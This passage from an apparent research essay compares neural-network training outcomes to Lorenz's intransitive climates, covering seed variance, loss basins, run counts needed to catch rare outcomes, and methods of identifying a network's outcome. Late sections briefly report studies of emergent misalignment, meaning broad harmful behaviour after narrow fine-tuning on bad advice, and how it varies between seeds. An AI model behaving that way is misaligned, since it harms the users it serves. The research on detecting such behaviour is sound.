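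Accuracy on these unfamiliar tests swung between 40% and 78% in one run and between 20% and 67% in the other, while the loss on new stories fell steadily. After about step 7,000 of 10,000, the swings faded and accuracy settled below 20%.

A single run thus lost and regained a skill with no visible change in its performance on ordinary text. Almost-intransitivity would produce this kind of behavior under constant conditions, but the conditions here changed. Xu doubled the importance of the memory test at step 4,000, and the learning rate was falling for most of the run. If it followed the usual curve down to zero, it was at about 28% of its peak by step 7,000. The swings may have stopped because the updates had become too small to sustain them.

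Xu tested something similar by raising the learning rate again late in training. The memory skill came back, but only briefly, so small steps are probably not the whole explanation. The weights also kept moving in one main direction, which accounted for 60–80% of their total displacement, and the swings were at right angles to it. A system that is still moving in this way has not reached its long-run statistics, so these two runs look more like a long approach to one final regime than a climate that alternates between two.

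### Longer training and new training stages

Song and Zheng describe the usual view that fine-tuning stays in the pretrained model's basin, while runs from random weights reach disconnected regions. More recent experiments have cast some doubt on this, mostly by training for longer or differently.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights on five subjects, including mathematics and code. They trained each model for five times as many steps as it took to reach its best performance on held-out examples. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so later steps could still move the weights.

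The average barrier between models for different subjects grew throughout, but stayed below 0.35. Kozodoi and colleagues call this moderate and suggest that the models never left the pretrained basin. They credit their training method, which freezes the original weights and learns only a restricted addition to them. But they did not compare it with ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show that the restriction was responsible.

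A barrier of 0.35 is also not obviously small. With the usual loss for language models, it lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 30% on average. By the end of training, a plain average of the five models' weights was 14 to 23 points less accurate than at its best. Interference between the subjects may account for part of that drop in accuracy. But the barrier was still rising when the experiment stopped, so the experiment does not show what would happen with more training.

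*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares two methods of training a language model further on one task after another. One tries random changes to the weights and follows those that score well, and the other is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. At every stage, blends of the two resulting models performed about as well as the models themselves. The paper concludes that both stay in one basin throughout. But it only compares models from the same stage, so both could have moved to a new basin together when a new stage began. Blending a model with its own version from an earlier stage would test that.

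A higher learning rate seems more likely to take a network away from where it started. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) uses a small network in which weights come in many pairs and only each pair's product affects the output, as in the network that outputs uvx. The starting weights represent features from pretraining, some of which the new task doesn't need. The network stayed close to those features when trained with small steps, but lost many of the unneeded ones when trained with large steps. Both versions reached almost zero loss on the new task, so the step size determined which of several good solutions the network found. The box networks that Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned mostly behaved similarly.

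Batch size may also matter. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that late in pretraining, large batches tend to lead to a deeper basin and small batches to a wider one. Its theory gives the long-run probability of finding the network in each basin. That probability describes how a single run divides its time only if the run can move between basins, as in a transitive system. The experiments compared separate runs of 20,480 steps with different batch sizes, and the results could look the same if each run settled in one basin and never left.

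### Whether a new objective acts like a season

Lorenz argued that winter breaks up the summer's circulation, so the next summer may settle into a different one. Changing a network's training objective and then restoring it could conceivably move the network to a different basin in the same way. This comparison is an inference, and it holds only if the new objective disturbs the network enough to erase the old regime.

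Training rarely meets both conditions. Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning usually happen once each, in sequence, so earlier conditions don't return as Lorenz's summers do. Garipov and colleagues raised and lowered the learning rate repeatedly, but the loss stayed low between successive snapshots, which suggests that the periods of high learning rate were too mild to move the network to another basin. In Xu's runs, the weights' main direction of movement after step 4,000 was about 71 degrees away from the earlier one. Doubling the weight of the memory test evidently helped to redirect training, but Xu never restored the original weighting.

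The branching experiment could test the idea directly by training a network on one objective, splitting it into many copies, training them on a second objective with different data orders, and then returning them all to the first. If the copies then follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs, the second objective acted like one of Lorenz's chaotic winters. If they all return to the original rule, the old regime survived the interruption. If they all adopt the same new rule, the second objective changed the outcome, but the data order did not affect which rule they adopted.

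## What can be forecast when several outcomes are possible

A developer who has trained a network wants to know how it will behave on untested inputs, and often how the next network trained by the same procedure will behave. If training has a single outcome, as in the first view, the results of thorough tests of one network on unfamiliar inputs would also apply to the next.

If training has several permanent outcomes, as in the second view, the procedure determines only which outcomes are possible and how often each occurs. To predict a particular network's behaviour, the developer also has to find out which outcome that network reached. The same is true under the third view once training has stopped, but one extremely long run could replace many short ones only under the third view.

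One run can also predict the average score of another run of the same procedure well but many of its individual answers poorly. In the fifty pretraining runs by van der Wal and colleagues, average test scores were very similar across seeds. They also compared individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. Over the same period, each model agreed more and more with its own final version. Lasting differences between runs would produce this pattern, although the falling learning rate also makes late snapshots of one run more alike.

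### Lorenz's trade-off

Lorenz concluded in 1975 that the easier it is to predict how a climate will change over time, the harder it is to predict how it depends on outside conditions. Persistence causes both effects. If a regime lasts for centuries, the next decade will probably resemble the last one, so forecasts in time are easy. But neither decade is typical of the long run, so a ten-year simulation is a poor basis for working out the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide. Lorenz wrote that a simulation for that purpose should ideally run longer than the period over which the climate can be predicted.

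Short runs of the cubic rule x′ = ax − x³ can mislead. At a = 2.6 the state usually keeps one sign for dozens of steps, so after twenty positive values it is safe to forecast that the next one will be positive. But if someone then runs twenty steps at a slightly larger a and gets negative values, the change in a will seem to have reversed the climate, even though the long-run average is zero in both cases.

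A single trained network is like one of these short runs. Because its weights are fixed, its behaviour is an excellent guide to how it will behave on the same kinds of input, but a poor guide to the effect of changing the training data. In the BERT study by Juneja and colleagues, 12 of the 100 networks were in the smaller cluster. If two developers each train one network by that procedure, the chance that the networks fall in different clusters is 2 × 0.12 × 0.88, or about 21%. On average, networks from the two clusters differ by about 20 percentage points on the sentence pairs where word overlap fails. If one developer had also changed the training data, the difference might well be attributed to that change.

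Lorenz warned that with small samples of weather, the difference between two sample averages may be a poor estimate of the difference between the two climates. He suggested holding the sea-surface temperature fixed in a model to remove one source of slow variation, but saw no similarly easy way to remove almost-intransitivity. A longer simulation can overcome the sampling problem in an almost-intransitive system, but in an intransitive system only a different starting state can reveal the other climates.

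### Repeated climates and repeated training runs

Climate scientists therefore run the same model from many starting states and call the collection an ensemble (a different use of the word from an ensemble of networks whose predictions are averaged). Margazoglou and colleagues identified competing climates by switching off the random variation in sunlight and seeing where different simulations ended up. They also let noisy simulations move between climates and used an automatic method to find groups in the output. Training a network with many seeds resembles the first of these methods. Applying the second to networks would require a training run that moves between regimes.

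A training procedure includes a rule for drawing the initial weights, so the share of runs that reach each outcome is a definite number. This is an advantage over repeated climate simulation, where the share of runs that end in a snowball Earth depends on which starting states the modeller chooses, and the laws of physics don't specify that choice.

Changing that rule can change the share. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), the seed determines which of two sorting algorithms a small transformer learns, and only one of them works on lists longer than those in training. A developer who wants that one could train many networks and keep those that pass a test on longer lists. The paper instead steers training by making the initial weights of one of the two layers larger than those of the other. With 100 seeds per setting, nearly all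 the networks learned the chosen algorithm. A plausible reason is that the layer with larger initial weights gets larger initial gradients, so it develops first and may solve the task before the other becomes involved. Here one can forecast how outcomes depend on conditions, but not the outcome of an individual run under the original settings.

Zhao and colleagues found that the frequency of an outcome can change gradually even when single runs seem to jump. They trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. The most common score jumped at a certain size. The share of networks that scored above 20% rose more gradually, apart from a sudden increase when a third layer made success possible. A developer who trained one network at each size might see scores improve smoothly or abruptly, depending on the random seeds.

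Averaging the members of an ensemble can hide the outcomes it was meant to reveal. For the BERT networks, the pooled average on the difficult word-overlap pairs is

0.88 × 0.301 + 0.12 × 0.096 ≈ 0.276

This number does not show that a minority averages 0.096. Margazoglou and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which projecting onto too few variables can merge distinct climates into one. The choice of measure matters for networks too. Across Zhao and colleagues' 80 retrained language models, the distribution of loss on exam questions had two peaks, but the distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak.

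Knowing a BERT network's cluster improves the forecast of its score mainly if it is in the smaller cluster, where scores have a standard deviation of only 3 percentage points. Scores in the larger cluster vary almost as much as those of all 100 networks together.

### How many runs are enough

If an outcome occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). With p = 0.12 this gives 23.4, so 24 runs are needed.

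The 12% is an estimate from 100 runs. An exact 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 6.4% to 20%, and the answer varies considerably across that range.

| Share of runs with the rarer outcome | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that three runs all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 51% |
| 12% | 24 | 68% |
| 6.4% | 46 | 82% |
| 1 in 48 | 143 | 94% |

The last row uses the share from the grammar task, where one network in 48 was an outlier. A single case is very weak evidence of how often outliers occur. The same kind of interval runs from about 0.05% to 11%, so the number of runs needed could be as low as 26 or well over 5,000.

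Even if 100 runs all behave alike, a different outcome that occurs in up to about 3% of runs could have been missed. Seeing an outcome once is also much easier than measuring how often it occurs, or recognizing that one odd network represents a separate outcome.

### What developers report about seeds

Experiments with very small models can easily meet these requirements. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies a three-layer transformer in which three circuits compete to solve the same task, and the initial weights influence which one wins. Running several thousand seeds took a few hours on eight processors. That many runs is not feasible for language models of useful size. Van der Wal and colleagues mention an earlier set of ten runs of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, whose intermediate versions are not public. An outcome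 with a 12% probability would not appear in any of ten runs about 28% of the time.

Researchers more often check three runs. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), which tests how language models learn grammatical constructions built around nouns for actions, reports that results were stable across three seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the highest and lowest seed was 0.020, and the gap was no more than 0.160 in 90% of 3,264 test conditions. But the scale deliberately compresses differences near and below the guessing level of 50%. The two BERT clusters, which average 30.1% and 9.6%, would differ by about 0.002 on it. This compression makes sense for measuring how much a model has learned, but it would hide a difference between guessing and consistently following the wrong rule.

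Some differences between runs, unlike those between the BERT clusters, are easy to spot from ordinary scores. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight language models with an unremarkable recipe, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so higher is worse. Three failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

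*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which trains models to reason in Greek, found that how much results varied between seeds depended on the behaviour measured. Across three seeds, the models always reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words long, but the share of questions on which they never gave an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. The paper estimates that a reliable comparison would need about 11 seeds per method for its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. These seed counts are for comparing averages. An outcome with a 12% chance of occurring in each run would still be absent from all 11 runs about a quarter of the time.

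Emergent misalignment, the broad harm that can follow narrow fine-tuning, also varies between seeds. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested two seeds for each open model. Two models showed the effect with both seeds, and three more showed a statistically significant effect with only one. These counts may overstate the difference between seeds, because an effect can fall just short of significance. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, shifted by 1.34 points with one seed and 2.29 with the other on a ten-point scale, and only the second shift was significant. The timing also varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last saved version without significant misalignment was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a stopping point chosen from the first run would have been too late for the second.

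### Cheaper ways to estimate the frequencies

Developers could repeat small runs and assume that a larger model has the same outcomes in similar proportions. Van der Wal and colleagues give some support for this. They measured how well models' internal signals encoded grammar and meaning during pretraining, and the changes correlated across model sizes at 0.94 to 0.99. But both of their outlier runs were of the largest model, and none of the forty runs of the four smaller sizes produced such an outlier, so repeating small runs would not have revealed this risk.

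Small models can also suggest outcomes that larger ones lack. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, exam scores split only for the smaller Qwen model when the data mix was the same, while question-forming scores split only for the deeper networks. Among the models Fehlauer and colleagues compared, predictions from different seeds converged again only in the larger ones, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent misalignment only in very large models. Repeated small runs are most informative when several sizes show a steady trend, but a new outcome may still appear at the next size.

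Branching is another way to save computing time, because the copies share the first part of training. If n copies split after a fraction f of the run, the total computation equals f + n(1 − f) full runs. For 24 copies, that is 3.3 full runs if they split after 90% of training and 19.4 if they split after 20%. However, a late split can reveal only the outcomes still possible at that point. In Frankle and colleagues' experiments with image networks, the basin was mostly determined within the first fifth of training, so copies split late would usually reach the same outcome even if fresh runs could reach several.

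The outcome can be settled even earlier in training. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that small transformers settle on a reasoning solution or a memorizing one within perhaps a few thousand steps near the start. The exact time depends on the initial weights. This claim is limited to tasks where the model can reach both solutions, and the same effect was not found in two other tasks, including the remainder arithmetic often used to study grokking.

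Branching after pretraining is a good way to find out which outcomes fine-tuning can produce from one particular pretrained model. A model pretrained with another seed may have different outcomes. In Yang and Park's cities experiment, the pretraining seed mostly determined how well a network generalized after fine-tuning.

The low-compute retraining that Zhao and colleagues used on Qwen is also better for showing that several outcomes can occur than for estimating how often they occur in ordinary pretraining. This is because it leaves out most of the variation that separate pretraining runs could introduce, and because the added training did not restore the model's original exam performance.

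### Finding out which outcome a network has

A developer can't tell from frequencies alone whether a particular network belongs to the majority. If earlier runs have produced networks with known behaviour, the developer can measure the loss barriers between them and the new one. Juneja and colleagues needed about a minute to compare a pair of networks, whereas fine-tuning one paraphrase network took about five hours on a graphics processor. They could measure the barriers using the loss on training data, so the method doesn't require a diagnostic set once the reference networks are available.

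This method assumes that low barriers go with shared behaviour, which was only partly true for BERT. With convexity gaps computed from 256 examples, a network's position relative to the two clusters correlated with its score on the difficult word-overlap pairs at a magnitude of 0.65, accounting for about 42% of the variance. With the ordinary loss barrier instead, the correlation was 0.49, or about 24% of the variance. RoBERTa had barriers just as large but no clear clusters. The method also can't predict an outcome that none of the reference networks has, although a network far from all of them would deserve closer testing.

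A diagnostic set tests behaviour directly, without relying on any theory about basins, and is the most dependable method here for a known shortcut. But someone must already have thought of the relevant rule and written examples that separate it from the alternatives. This can be hard. Rearranged questions, for example, separated the paraphrase clusters less well than familiar questions did. Two networks can also pass the same diagnostic set but differ in ways it doesn't cover. The Greek models' choice of language, for instance, didn't reveal their trouble with the answer format.

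Internal signals may help predict how a network will treat unfamiliar inputs when those inputs are not available. Li and colleagues studied transformers that had learned either to count brackets or to check their nesting. In a badly nested string, more brackets have closed than opened by some point. Some attention heads consistently gave such points either more or less attention than all other points. When a head did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, the network usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones.

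This worked even though some of those heads turned out to suppress the nesting rule instead of carrying it out. The pattern is a symptom of the rule, and researchers learned what it indicates by comparing many networks whose answers were already known. The link between pattern and rule would need to be checked again for a different task or design.

Predicting the outcome during training would save more effort, but the evidence so far is mostly about performance. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) used records from the first few epochs of 23,788 runs, such as loss, accuracy and the size of the weights, to predict final accuracy and training failures. Most of the predictive power was available after one epoch. But the predictions also used each run's settings, which varied, and the study deliberately included many runs near the boundary between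 success and failure. Accurate forecasts of final accuracy would have done little to separate the two inference clusters of BERT networks, because their average accuracies on familiar sentences differed by only half a percentage point.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared pretraining runs with the same settings and could recognize the two outliers from statistics of the weights. The outliers started to look unusual long before their scores fell. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to forecast final performance reliably. *An Emergent Mirage* found no consistent warning of emergent misalignment in the weight changes and gradients it tracked.

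Zhang and colleagues had more success with forecasts made before fine-tuning. They could use a model's internal response to a test question to predict how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning on bad advice. But all runs that start from the same model have the same internal responses before fine-tuning. These responses can therefore help forecast which questions will tend to get misaligned answers, but not how the answers will differ between seeds.
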